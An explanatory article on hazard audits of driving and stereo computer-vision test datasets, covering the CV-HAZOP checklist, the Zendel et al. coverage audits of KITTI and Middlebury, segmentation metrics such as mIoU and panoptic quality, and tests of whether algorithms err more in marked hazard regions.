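# Auditing driving and segmentation test datasets for visual hazards

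## What a hazard audit of a test dataset checks

Engineers judge a camera system by running it on a fixed collection of images called the test dataset. In a hazard audit, an auditor searches that dataset for conditions that tend to make camera systems fail, such as glare, fog, reflections or a dirty lens. The auditor needs no vision software, and lists which conditions appear in at least one image and which appear in none.

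Cityscapes is a large, widely used collection of street photographs from 50 cities, most of them German. Researchers use it to test programs that label every pixel of an image as a category such as road, car, person or sky. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), who built it, write in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that they deliberately did not record in adverse weather, such as heavy rain or snow, because they believed it needs specialised techniques and datasets. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists daytime scenes and "good/medium weather conditions". A good score on Cityscapes therefore can't tell a carmaker how a program will perform when low sun reflects off a wet road and the glare hides the lane ahead. A few frames may include damp streets, since "medium" weather is a loose term, but a single score for the whole test set would not show how the program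 did on them.

### Why a good score is not enough

A test case consists of an input image and its ground truth, the reference answer that engineers compare with the system's output. Human annotators usually draw the ground truth for pixel labels, while ground truth for depth may come from a laser scanner.

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program follows its specification, from validation, which checks that it can do its task even under difficult conditions. Validation is harder in computer vision because there are so many possible inputs. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) calculate that there are about $10^{739811}$ possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels. Most of those are noise, but the rest are still too many to test. Testers usually group inputs into classes that should cause the program similar problems, then test representatives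 of each class.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, in a short article for the magazine ERCIM News, give "all images that contain a glare" as one such class. They hope that engineers could then replace a million kilometres of test driving with 100 well-chosen ones, though this ratio is not a measured result. It also assumes that all glares affect the algorithm in much the same way, but a faint highlight on a car door is plainly a different test from blinding glare on the road.

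Unlike a hazard audit, a public benchmark is meant to rank programs on a common set of images. A ranking on easy images can be sound without showing whether the winner is fit for a difficult road. Zendel and colleagues observed in 2015 that algorithms with high benchmark scores often did poorly in real scenes. Programs have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains. *Ultra* (2026), a paper on labelling images in bad weather, reports that models trained only on clear scenes still lose considerable accuracy in adverse ones. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) describes a sharp drop in performance with rain on the lens, darkness, snow, haze and glare from a low sun. Its experiments use a benchmark of images from fixed outdoor cameras that deliberately includes such conditions, yet glare accounts for only 13 percent. If that percentage describes the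 test set of 38 scenes, about five of them show glare.

### Visual hazards and the list of them

A visual hazard is a condition in the scene, the air, the optics or the sensor that can degrade the output of a vision algorithm. Glare on a shiny surface washes out whatever lies beneath the bright spot. Occlusion hides part of an object, as when a parked van blocks half of a pedestrian from view. A shop window can reflect the street so clearly that a program mistakes the reflected cars for real ones. Fog, a weather hazard, obscures distant parts of the scene more than near ones. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) mentions dried mud on a lens that leaves part of the image out of focus.

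*WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a benchmark of driving scenes, distinguishes visual hazards from driving hazards such as crashes and near-misses. Either can occur without the other. If a child runs in front of a car at noon under an even grey sky, the situation is dangerous but the image is easy to read. An empty motorway at sunset endangers nobody, but the sun may still blind the camera. A large archive of near-crashes is therefore no substitute for a dataset of visual hazards, though a visual hazard can lead to a crash if the system misses something important.

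The main checklist of visual hazards comes from a safety method called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which originated in the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" or "reverse", and ask what each combination could mean. In a chemical plant, for example, they would combine "more" with "pressure" and ask what happens when the pressure in a vessel rises above its design value. The guide words are meant to help experts identify deviations they would not have thought of unprompted.

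For CV-HAZOP, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to a generic camera system, from the light source through the air and the objects to the lens, the electronics and the algorithm. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and others had several readings, and after a year's work the experts had 947 meaningful entries. One entry combines an object's reflectance with the guide words "as well as". The experts took this to mean an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, which produces a diffuse reflection with a highlight. The hazard is that glare distorts the recognition of objects. Wet asphalt under a low sun is an example. According to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), the published list has since grown to 1,470 entries, so no version can be assumed complete. An auditor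 keeps the entries that matter for the task, and the dataset's hazard coverage is the share of those entries for which it has an acceptable image.

### Two tasks and their scores

The entries that matter depend on the algorithm's task. Much of the work on hazard audits concerns stereo matching and segmentation.

Stereo matching estimates depth from two images that two cameras take at the same moment, side by side. For each pixel in the left image the algorithm looks for the pixel in the right image that shows the same point of the scene. The horizontal shift between the two positions is the disparity, $d$, and it shrinks with distance. With a focal length $f$ in pixels and a distance $B$ between the cameras, the depth is

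$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

If $f$ is 700 pixels and $B$ is half a metre, a disparity of 35 pixels puts an object 10 metres away, and a disparity of 7 pixels puts it 50 metres away. A reading two pixels too low moves the near object only to about 10.6 metres, but it moves the far one to 70 metres. Researchers often score a stereo algorithm by the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than a set threshold, which is two pixels in CV-HAZOP. Characteristic hazards for stereo matching include blank white walls, which have nothing to match, fences, which have too many identical matches, and highlights, which can sit on a different part of the surface in each image.

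Segmentation divides an image into labelled regions. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, so a row of parked cars becomes one area of "car". Instance segmentation separates the individual cars. In *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), Kirillov, He and colleagues proposed a task that combines the two. Every pixel receives a class, and pixels of countable things such as cars and people also receive the number of the object they belong to. Sky, road and grass, which they call "stuff", need no such number.

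The usual score for semantic segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels that the algorithm correctly labels as $c$, $FP_c$ the number that it wrongly labels as $c$, and $FN_c$ the number of pixels of class $c$ that it misses. Then, for $C$ classes,

$$IoU_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad mIoU = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} IoU_c.$$

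For example, an algorithm might segment an image with 80 road pixels and 20 car pixels. It labels 12 of the car pixels correctly, mislabels the other 8 as road, and mislabels 4 road pixels as car. The IoU is 12/(12+4+8) = 0.50 for car and 76/(76+8+4) = 0.86 for road, so the mean (mIoU) is 0.68. The algorithm labeled 88 percent of the pixels correctly, but the mIoU is lower because the small class counts as much as the large one.

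This averaging protects small classes but not rare conditions, because researchers normally add up the pixel counts over all test images before they compute the score. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports results on images from *ACDC* (2021), a dataset with 4,006 driving images from fog, night, rain and snow and 1,503 from normal conditions. One model, trained on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear-weather images only, reached an mIoU of 75.09 percent over all conditions together, with 78.57 in clear weather, 78.65 in rain, 76.97 in snow, 83.48 in fog and 57.81 at night. The overall figure doesn't show the drop of more than 20 points from clear weather to night. The model scored higher in fog than in clear weather, which may be because the foggy scenes were less crowded. This result shows why the word "can" matters in the definition of a visual hazard, since an image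 that contains one isn't necessarily hard for a given model.

For panoptic segmentation, Kirillov and colleagues introduced panoptic quality, or PQ. The score works on whole segments instead of single pixels. A predicted segment $p$ matches a ground-truth segment $g$ of the same class only if their IoU is greater than 0.5, and since segments may not overlap, each can have at most one partner. Matched pairs are the true positives, predictions without a partner are false positives, and ground-truth segments without a partner are false negatives. For each class,

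$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{(p,g)\in TP} IoU(p,g)}{|TP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FN|},$$

and the final score is the average over classes. The formula is also the product of two parts, the mean IoU of the matched pairs and a recognition score that falls with every missed or invented object.

Suppose an image contains three cars and the algorithm predicts three. Two predictions match with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.7. The third overlaps its car with an IoU of only 0.45, below the 0.5 threshold for a match, so it counts as both a false positive and a false negative. PQ is then 1.6/(2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.53. If the third IoU had been 0.55, PQ would have been 2.15/3 = 0.72. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026), a paper on segmentation scores, criticises this instability around the threshold. Hazards such as mild blur or glare at the edge of an object can push a match just below 0.5, and a small loss of outline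 then counts as a missed car.

PQ, as Kirillov and colleagues define it, also excludes pixels that annotators marked as void, meaning ambiguous or outside the list of classes. This is fair to the algorithm, but where glare or mud has hidden part of an image, an annotator may well mark that part as void. The hazard is then present in the dataset but doesn't affect the score.

### Positive, border and negative test cases

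The void rule does not specify what a system should do when it cannot see. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* addresses this with three types of test case borrowed from software testing. A positive test case shows normal operation, which the algorithm should handle without trouble. A border case lies at the edge of what the specification covers, and the algorithm should still produce a meaningful answer. In a negative test case, the algorithm must fail in a defined way, such as by marking the affected area as invalid.

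One border case in that paper is a pair of cameras whose lenses are about equally dirty but in different places. A lens with a visible crack across the centre of the image is a negative case. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a benchmark with a cruder negative case, a blank frame. Whether an image is a border or negative case depends on the system's specification. The sunlit wet road is a border case for a driver-assistance system that its maker has approved for rain, but it could be a negative case for a system approved only for dry roads. Zendel argues in his 2023 dissertation that using only positive cases can also encourage wild guesses, because under the usual scoring a guess at a difficult scene can only improve the result, while admitting failure earns no points.

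An audit can use several kinds of evidence to judge how well a dataset tests for visual hazards. Experts search the dataset with a checklist to find which hazards occur in it, and error measurements show whether algorithms do worse where the experts saw a hazard. Some benchmarks label every image with a severity for each group of hazards, so algorithms can be scored separately on, say, strong overexposure. Negative tests use images for which the right output is a refusal. Surveys of the conditions recorded in other driving datasets cover many more images, but usually in coarser categories such as "rain" or "night". Automatic tagging could extend the search to collections too large for people to inspect, though the tagger would make some mistakes. Statistical coverage measures address how many images of a hazard, and which combinations of hazards, a test needs before a low error rate means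 much.

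## Expert searches of stereo datasets with a hazard checklist

Zendel and colleagues published a hazard audit of three stereo datasets in 2015 and a larger one in 2017. In both, experts searched well-known collections of image pairs for at least one example of each entry on a hazard checklist. One collection, KITTI, contains road scenes recorded from a moving car. It covered about 26 percent of the relevant entries in the first audit but only 12 percent in the second, although the second included more KITTI images. The figure depends a good deal on how the auditors word the checklist and what they accept as an example.

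### The steps of an audit

An auditor first writes down the algorithm's task and its domain, the conditions in which it has to work. In the 2015 audit, the task was to compute depth from two fixed, perfectly synchronised cameras, using greyscale images and no earlier frames. The domain was indoor rooms and roads, including roads in snow, fog and rain. These choices partly determine which gaps an audit finds. If the auditors had left out bad weather, a dataset's lack of fog would not have counted as a gap.

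The auditor then goes through the generic checklist and discards the entries that can't matter for the task. For example, a light that flickers between frames doesn't affect an algorithm that uses only a single pair of images.

Many of the remaining entries need new wording because the generic list has to serve every kind of vision algorithm. For example, the entry on objects with both shiny and dull surfaces is nearly identical to another that gives the hazard as local overexposure instead of distorted recognition, so an analyst could file almost any highlight under either. The later checklist for stereo matching by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017, *Supplemental Material*) separates the two by what the left and right images show. One entry requires a large glare spot that hides different parts of the object in the two images, which happens when the lamp is close to both the object and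 the cameras. An algorithm that matches the spot in one image to the spot in the other gets the wrong depth for the surface. The other entry requires glare that hides the same part in both images, which leaves the algorithm with a white patch and no texture to match.

Zendel and colleagues advise analysts to get an overview of the dataset before searching for particular checklist entries, noting scenes with visible lamps or sun, large glare spots, near-perfect mirror images, transparent objects, bad exposure and large occlusions. Analysts then look for a fitting image for each entry in turn. If several would do, they choose one that shows only the hazard in question, because that makes an algorithm's errors easier to explain. If no such image exists, they choose the one with the strongest effect over the largest area. Zendel and colleagues could not always find a separate image for each hazard.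 In Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, they had to use the same frame for the entries on near and distant objects out of focus.

The analyst records the chosen image under the entry's number, and the image becomes a hazard frame. Entries that still have no image at the end are the coverage gaps. Zendel and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that each gap also informally specifies a new test image, because the entry describes what the image has to show.

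The auditor can also turn the result into a single figure. If $R$ is the number of relevant entries, and $x_i$ is 1 when the dataset has at least one acceptable image for entry $i$ and 0 otherwise, then hazard coverage is

$$H = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} x_i.$$

A dataset with acceptable images for 70 of 100 relevant entries has a coverage of 70 percent. A dataset with one foggy image gets the same credit for fog as a dataset with a thousand, so coverage doesn't show whether there are enough foggy images to estimate an error rate.

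### The 2015 audit of Middlebury and KITTI

For the first audit, six experts, some of whom already knew the generic checklist, sorted its 947 entries. They judged 552 entries not applicable to stereo matching and 289 relevant. They set the other 106 aside as not determinable, because nobody could check them from the images without knowing more about how the dataset was made. They reworded only about a fifth of the entries, to make them more specific.

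The experts divided the checklist entries evenly among themselves and searched three datasets. Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014 contain indoor scenes photographed under controlled conditions, and KITTI contains road scenes. Each expert had to mark every assigned hazard at least once in each dataset that contained it. The annotation software showed the images in random order so that file order would not bias the experts' choices.

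| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of 289 relevant entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

Zendel and colleagues give only the counts. The percentages in the last column come from dividing the number of hazards found by 289.

They explain KITTI's lead by its size and by the lack of control over conditions on a public road. Some of its images have motion blur, and in others the car's windscreen reflects light into the camera. Size seems to help little, though, since KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. A new image of an ordinary street mostly repeats what earlier images contain.

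KITTI may contain difficult images beyond the 62 marked pairs, because the experts didn't mark every occurrence of a hazard. Doing so would have taken more effort than they could justify for a first trial. Even if KITTI contained dozens of overexposed images, one would be enough for the entry on overexposure.

Zendel and colleagues don't report how many different entries the three datasets cover together. The total is at least 76, the count for KITTI alone, and would be 167 if no two datasets shared a hazard. Combined coverage is therefore between 26 and 58 percent, and at least 122 relevant entries had no image in any of the three datasets.

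Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, too little texture or occlusion. All three datasets lacked many effects of interacting light sources, of the sensor, and of the medium (the air or water between the scene and the camera). The missing medium effects matter most for driving, because the auditors explicitly included fog, rain and snow in the domain. It is less surprising that an indoor dataset has no rain, and a dataset's coverage can look poor simply because the domain is wider than the dataset's makers intended.

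### The 2017 audit and its stereo checklist

Two years later, Zendel and colleagues identified a weakness in their first method. Each analyst had to interpret the generic entries for the task at hand, and different analysts could read the same entry quite differently. One might count any highlight on a car as glare, while another might count only a highlight that hides part of the car. Their counts would then differ even for the same images.

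Their remedy was a specialised checklist with one agreed description for each entry, stating as precisely as possible what a test image must show. In his dissertation, Zendel calls this rewriting "concretization". The group excluded most hazards that involve time and started with about 750 generic entries. They quickly dropped those unrelated to stereo matching, which left 350. They then discussed these one by one, removed some as too extreme for the domain, and merged many that would have led to the same test image. The final list has 117 entries. They found that the list needs another revision after its first use, because some misunderstandings only appear when people try to apply it.

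The rules for accepting an image also became stricter. Every condition in the description had to hold, and the affected part had to have valid ground truth and be large enough to matter. The paper gives 1/64 of the image as an example of sufficient size. In a KITTI image of 1242 by 375 pixels, that is about 7,300 pixels, or a square with 85-pixel sides, so a glint on a distant bumper would not qualify. At least two people examined each dataset.

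The team limited the search to public datasets with ground truth and at least ten test images. They combined these into five groups: all the Middlebury sets, both editions of KITTI, Sintel, the difficult road scenes of HCI Training, and the computer-generated Freiburg dataset. They skipped the part of Freiburg with flying objects because its scenes were too chaotic to examine in a reasonable time. They also left out two newer driving datasets, Oxford RobotCar and SYNTHIA, because each had more than 100,000 images and had appeared too recently for anyone to work through them.

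The analysts made 76 accepted finds, a total unrelated to the 76 hazards in KITTI in 2015. HCI, Freiburg and Sintel had 16 each (14 percent coverage), and KITTI and Middlebury had 14 each (12 percent). Some hazards turned up in more than one group, so the finds cover only 48 different entries, or 41 percent of the list. According to the paper, 50 entries have no coverage.

Those two numbers add up to 98, which leaves 19 of the 117 entries unexplained. Zendel and colleagues say they removed disputed entries, where ground truth was missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed. The 19 are probably the entries for which analysts had proposed only disputed images. The paper doesn't state this, but its supplementary lists fit this explanation well. They contain 21 entries with a disputed image and no accepted one, and two of those are also among the published gaps, which leaves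 19. The fit isn't perfect, since the accepted images in the same lists cover 47 entries, not 48. The counts below use 47.

Zendel and colleagues also state which part of the scene or camera each of the 117 entries belongs to. Grouping the accepted finds by part shows where the datasets are weakest.

| Where the hazard arises | Entries on the stereo checklist | Entries with an accepted image |
|---|---|---|
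| Light sources | 19 | 12 |
| Air or another medium | 10 | 3 |
| A single object | 25 | 12 |
| Several objects together | 29 | 11 |
| Lens and camera optics | 25 | 9 |
| Sensor electronics | 9 | 0 |

The weak spots are much the same as in 2015. None of the nine entries on sensor electronics has an accepted image, and the three weak entries on the medium have only one each. The image of fog or haze comes from Sintel, an animated film. The image of fast particles with motion blur comes from a Freiburg animation titled "a rain of stones". The image of hailstones, snowflakes or raindrops that look like parts of the scene comes from HCI. A carmaker who used only KITTI would have had no accepted image for any of the ten entries on the medium.

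Of the 47 covered entries, 15 appear only in the two computer-generated datasets. Without those datasets, coverage falls from 40 to 27 percent. Computer-generated images have the advantage of exact ground truth, even behind fog or on a mirror. Hazard coverage counts computer-generated and real hazards equally, but fog in a film only has to look convincing to an audience, and an algorithm that copes with it may still fail in real fog.

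The five groups overlap little. Of the 47 covered entries, 26 have an accepted image in only one group. Using all five therefore covers about three times as many entries as using the best single group, without recording new images.

### Missing tests

Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the uncovered entries as suggestions for new datasets. They classed 16 as border cases and 16 as negative cases. Half of the 32 concern the camera itself, including 12 of the 16 negative cases.

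Several of the border cases involve epipolar lines. For any point in the left image of a stereo pair, the geometry of the cameras restricts the matching point in the right image to one line, called the epipolar line. Software normally aligns the images so that this line is a horizontal row of pixels. An algorithm then searches only that row for a match, which saves time and avoids many errors. Two similar things are therefore most dangerous when they lie on the same row.

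One missing test shows a lamp and its reflection in this position. The example in the supplementary list is a candle on a table with a large mirror directly behind it. With the focal length of 700 pixels and camera spacing of half a metre from the earlier example, a lamp 10 metres away has a disparity of 35 pixels. If the algorithm matches the lamp to a reflection 20 pixels to its right in the right image, the disparity drops to 15 pixels and the lamp seems to be about 23 metres away. If the reflection were above the lamp instead, the algorithm would never test it as a match.

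Other missing tests of this type include a reflection of the recording car beside objects that resemble parts of it, two objects of different sizes that look identical because the larger one is farther away, and a regular row of lights along one epipolar line. The supplementary list notes that the last case can happen when lights are far away or line up with the horizon. Street lamps along a straight road at night might produce such a row.

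Dirt is a problem for stereo matching partly because it rarely affects both cameras in the same way. In the border case, both lenses are equally dirty, but a patch of the scene may still be sharp in one image and smeared in the other, and the algorithm has to determine whether the two patches show the same thing. In the negative case, the image stays sharp outside the crack in the lens, so a system that checks only overall sharpness could miss the damage and continue to output depths.

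Rolling shutter is also on the negative list. A rolling-shutter sensor reads its rows one after another instead of all at once, so a fast-moving car can appear slanted. Many ordinary cameras work this way, and it would be odd for a carmaker that uses one to treat every such image as outside the specification. Zendel and colleagues drew the line between border and negative cases for a very broad domain, which included indoor scenes as well as streets in difficult weather.

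Some gaps would take much more work to close than others. One entry requires identical left and right images, which according to the supplementary list are easy to produce by supplying the same image twice. A tester could also invert the brightness of one image to simulate a camera that delivers a negative, or apply the wrong brightness curve. However, a scene split between heavy rain and a dry area under a roof needs the right place and weather. A cloud of pollen or small leaves in front of the whole scene would be difficult to arrange with reliable ground truth, because the particles could also disturb the laser scanner.

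The 32 published entries are a selection, and it isn't obvious that they are the most urgent ones for driving. The selection omits uncovered entries such as a pair in which one image is largely overexposed while the other still shows plenty of detail, and bright light that spills over the edges of a window because it is much darker inside than outside. A driver is more likely to encounter similar conditions at the end of a tunnel than to be between two parallel mirrors, which is one of the 32 published entries.

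### What the coverage figure depends on

KITTI dropped from 26 to 12 percent even though the second audit covered more images. The first audit covered 194 image pairs, and the second covered the 394 pairs with ground truth from both editions of the dataset. The drop must therefore come from differences in the checklist, the acceptance rules or the thoroughness of the search.

Duplicates on the earlier list probably explain part of the drop in coverage. In 2015 the experts found 57 hazards in 17 image pairs of Middlebury 2014, more than three per pair. If several entries describe nearly the same effect, one image can satisfy all of them. Once such entries were merged, that image counted only once. Merging also shortens the list, so coverage need not fall, but it will if the dataset already covered most of the merged entries. Common effects such as overexposure may well have had more near-duplicates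 than rare ones.

The rule on ground truth may explain another part. KITTI's reference depths come from a laser scanner, and Zendel and colleagues report that reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disturb the scanner too. Ground truth exists for 45.7 percent of all the pixels they evaluated in KITTI, but for only 37.4 percent of those inside the marked hazards. A strict auditor will therefore reject some images because the hazard is strong. That is reasonable, since an image without ground truth is a poor test. But a gap can then mean either that the dataset lacks the hazard or that it contains the hazard without usable ground truth, and the two problems need different remedies.

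Zendel and colleagues list 65 disputed images in addition to the 76 accepted ones, which gives an idea of how much the acceptance rules matter. The next table shows how many entries each group would cover if an auditor accepted all the disputed images.

| Dataset group | Entries with an accepted image | Coverage | Entries with an accepted or disputed image | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury | 14 | 12% | 23 | 20% |
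| KITTI | 14 | 12% | 21 | 18% |
| Sintel | 16 | 14% | 21 | 18% |
| Freiburg | 16 | 14% | 23 | 20% |
| HCI | 16 | 14% | 44 | 38% |
| All five together | 47 | 40% | 68 | 58% |

The five groups have almost the same coverage under the strict rules, but HCI has nearly twice the coverage of any other group under the loose ones. A difference of a few percentage points is therefore a poor reason to choose one dataset over another, at least without looking at the disputed images. The list of gaps is somewhat more reliable, because 49 of the 117 entries have no image under either set of rules.

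It's harder to say how often the analysts disagreed, because the supplementary lists don't record whether an image was in dispute because of missing ground truth, a small area or a difference of opinion. Neither audit reports a rate of agreement, such as how often two people working separately reached the same verdict on an entry. In 2015 the experts split the entries among themselves, and the paper mentions no second check.

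Analysts can also overlook hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that a dataset contains 50 of the listed hazards and an analyst notices each with a probability of 80 percent. The audit would then report ten false gaps on average. A second analyst with the same skill, working independently, would reduce that to two. A gap therefore means only that nobody found an acceptable image. This is fairly strong evidence that the hazard is absent from the 23 image pairs of Middlebury 2014, but weaker evidence for Freiburg, for which the authors list more than 35,000 images.

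The 2015 coverage figures leave out 106 entries that nobody can judge from images. If all 106 were relevant, the total would be 395 entries, and KITTI would cover 19 percent if it contained none of the 106 and 46 percent if it contained all of them. The 2017 list still has entries that are difficult to check by eye. One requires disparities of exactly half or a third of a pixel, which an analyst can confirm only from the ground truth values. Another requires a camera with markedly rectangular pixels, but software may have removed the distortion before publication. A dataset's makers could answer many such questions from their camera's data sheet, so it is worth asking them.

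Hazard coverage also gives every entry the same weight. Fog counts as much as a large concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down. *CV-HAZOP* was meant to allow something better, according to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which describes the checklist as a basis for rating how critical each risk is and calculating coverage from the ratings. If entry $i$ has the weight $w_i$, the weighted coverage is

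$$H_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If a list has only two entries, fog with a weight of 10 and the concave mirror with a weight of 1, a dataset that contains only fog scores 91 percent and one that contains only the mirror scores 9 percent. The unweighted formula gives both 50 percent. Neither audit used such weights. To set them sensibly, an auditor would need to know how often each hazard occurs in the domain and how much harm it does, which would differ between a delivery van and a warehouse robot.

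Zendel concludes in his dissertation that stereo datasets concentrate on standard situations and include few visual hazards. The audits support this if he means kinds of hazard, since even the loosest count for all five groups leaves more than 40 percent of the stereo checklist uncovered. They don't show how many images are difficult, because the analysts looked for one good example per entry and had no reason to count the rest.

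### Use of the checklist since 2017

A limited literature search found no later audit that applied the checklist to other existing datasets. Such audits may still exist, particularly inside companies, which have little reason to publish the gaps in their own test data.

Later papers recommend the approach. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* proposes that a test dataset for computer vision could count as complete when it includes every risk on the checklist, but doesn't apply this standard to an actual dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends HAZOP for finding labelling errors and gaps in driving data, such as a lack of pedestrians at night. It warns that the method is labour-intensive, relies on expert judgement and gives qualitative results.

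Audits may be rare mainly because they take so much work. Even the second audit had to leave out two large datasets that its authors wanted to include. Starting from the 117 published entries could save much of this work when auditing another stereo dataset. For a different task, such as segmentation, most of the entries about left and right images would be useless, and experts would have to go back to the generic list. Zendel's group did this for segmentation, but used the result to collect new images for WildDash instead of auditing an existing dataset.

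## Whether algorithms fail where hazards were marked

A coverage gap matters only if the missing hazard would have made an algorithm fail. An expert who marks a highlight on a car door as a hazard is in effect predicting that an algorithm will go wrong there, and a tester can check this by running one. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues tested six stereo algorithms on the hazards from their first audit. All six had higher error rates in the marked areas than over whole images, typically about 1.6 times as high. Those algorithms are now outdated, but the stereo networks in a 2025 competition still did much worse on glass and mirrors than on other surfaces.

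### Four masks and what they separate

The experts had drawn a rough outline around each hazard they found, or several outlines if the hazard affected separate parts of the image. This gave 55 outlines in Middlebury 2006, 80 in Middlebury 2014 and 101 in KITTI.

Three of the six algorithms were older and fairly simple. SAD compares small blocks of pixels by adding up their differences in brightness, CEN compares the patterns of lighter and darker pixels in each block, and SGBM also penalises sudden jumps in depth. The other three, cost-volume filtering (CVF), PatchMatch (PM) and cross-scale cost aggregation (SCAA), were newer and more complex. None of the six used a neural network.

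A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by at least two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer. Zendel and colleagues chose this generous threshold because they wanted to know whether an algorithm had found roughly the right match, not how precise it was. For an area $m$, which they call a mask, the error rate is

$$e_m = \frac{\text{wrong pixels in } m}{\text{pixels in } m \text{ with ground truth}},$$

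where the numerator also counts only pixels with ground truth. They calculated it for four masks:

- the outlined hazard
- a box of equal size with the same centre
- a box of equal size at a random place in the same image
- the whole image, except for a strip at the left edge where the second camera's view is blocked

The main result comes from comparing the outline with the whole image, but error rates in small areas vary a lot, and images with a marked hazard may be harder throughout. The random box is also small and in the same image, but its position doesn't depend on the hazard, so comparing it with the whole image shows how much these two problems matter. Comparing the box around the hazard with the random box tests the effect of position alone. Comparing the outline with the box around the hazard shows whether the exact shape matters, which is useful because boxes are much quicker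 to draw.

The table gives the error rate in the outlined areas divided by the rate for the whole image.

| Algorithm | KITTI | Middlebury 2014 | Middlebury 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| CEN | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| SGBM | 1.84 | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| CVF | 1.29 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| PM | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| SCAA | 1.05 | 1.97 | 1.15 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 2.23. In a later journal version, which Zendel reprints in his dissertation, they range from 1.07 to 2.31. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 30 to 60 percent, so the table doesn't show whether an algorithm is still usable near a hazard. The newer algorithms generally had lower error rates and a smaller gap in percentage points.

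The ratios probably understate the harm a little, because the whole image includes the hazard. Suppose a hazard fills a tenth of an image, and an algorithm gets 40 percent of the pixels wrong there and 20 percent elsewhere. The error rate for the whole image is 22 percent, so the ratio is 1.8 instead of 2. The whole images also contain hazards that nobody outlined.

### The significance test

A few very bad images alone could produce a high ratio. The journal version therefore adds a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a difference is consistent across image pairs.

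For each image pair, the tester subtracts the error rate in one mask from the rate in the other. The tester then ranks the differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, so that the smallest gets rank 1. Each rank then gets back the sign of its difference, and the sum of the signed ranks is $W$. If the choice of mask made no difference, positive and negative ranks would roughly cancel out. With $N$ differences other than zero, the test value is

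$$z = \frac{W}{\sqrt{N(N+1)(2N+1)/6}}.$$

If the masks were equally difficult, a $z$ value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur in about 5 percent of cases. Suppose the hazard area is harder in eight of ten image pairs, and the two exceptions have ranks 2 and 3. The exceptions' ranks add up to 5 and the other eight ranks add up to 50, so $W$ is 50 − 5 = 45 and $z$ is 2.29, which is significant at the 5 percent level.

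In the next table, a positive value means that the first area in the column heading was harder.

| Algorithm | Outline against whole image | Box against random box | Outline against box | Random box against whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 4.79 | 3.55 | 4.54 | 0.46 |
| CEN | 5.95 | 4.70 | 3.22 | 0.08 |
| SGBM | 4.89 | 4.15 | 2.74 | −0.33 |
| CVF | 2.19 | 2.48 | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| PM | 4.03 | 3.37 | 0.20 | −0.81 |
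| SCAA | 0.87 | 1.40 | 0.58 | −1.18 |
| All six together | 9.64 | 8.23 | 4.89 | −1.10 |

The second column is the most convincing because the two boxes are the same size and come from the same image. The box around the hazard was significantly harder than the random box for five of the six algorithms. The random boxes were about as hard as the whole images, so neither the small size of the boxes nor the choice of images seems to explain the result.

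SCAA's test value stayed below 1.96 in every comparison, although the marked areas were harder for it too. These values don't show that SCAA copes with hazards, since it had the highest ratio of all six algorithms on Middlebury 2014. The test combines the three datasets, and KITTI supplies 62 of the 98 image pairs with a marked hazard. SCAA's ratio on KITTI was only 1.05, which probably lowered its test value.

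The values for all six algorithms together look stronger than they are, because the algorithms were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the others.

The result also depends on how missing depth values are scored. SAD, CEN and SGBM ran with filters that discard doubtful matches, including those in areas with too little texture. On a blank wall they may therefore have given no depth, which counted as an error even though a car can handle a missing depth more safely than a wrong one. These are also the only three algorithms for which the exact outline was significantly harder than the box. Missing values are unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because CVF and PM ran without these filters and still did significantly worse at the hazards.

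### What the experiment leaves open

The experts may simply have marked areas that looked difficult, and the comparison with random boxes doesn't rule this out. On a street, a random box often lands on plain road surface, while hazards tend to be on cars, windows and signs. These objects have edges where the depth changes suddenly, and stereo algorithms make errors at such edges even in perfect light. A matt car of the same size at the same distance would be a fairer control for a shiny car. Comparing the same scene with and without the highlight would be better still, and both versions are easy to produce with computer graphics. Zendel and colleagues recommend series of images in which a hazard gets gradually stronger, so that testers can see at what point an algorithm fails, but they had no such series for this experiment.

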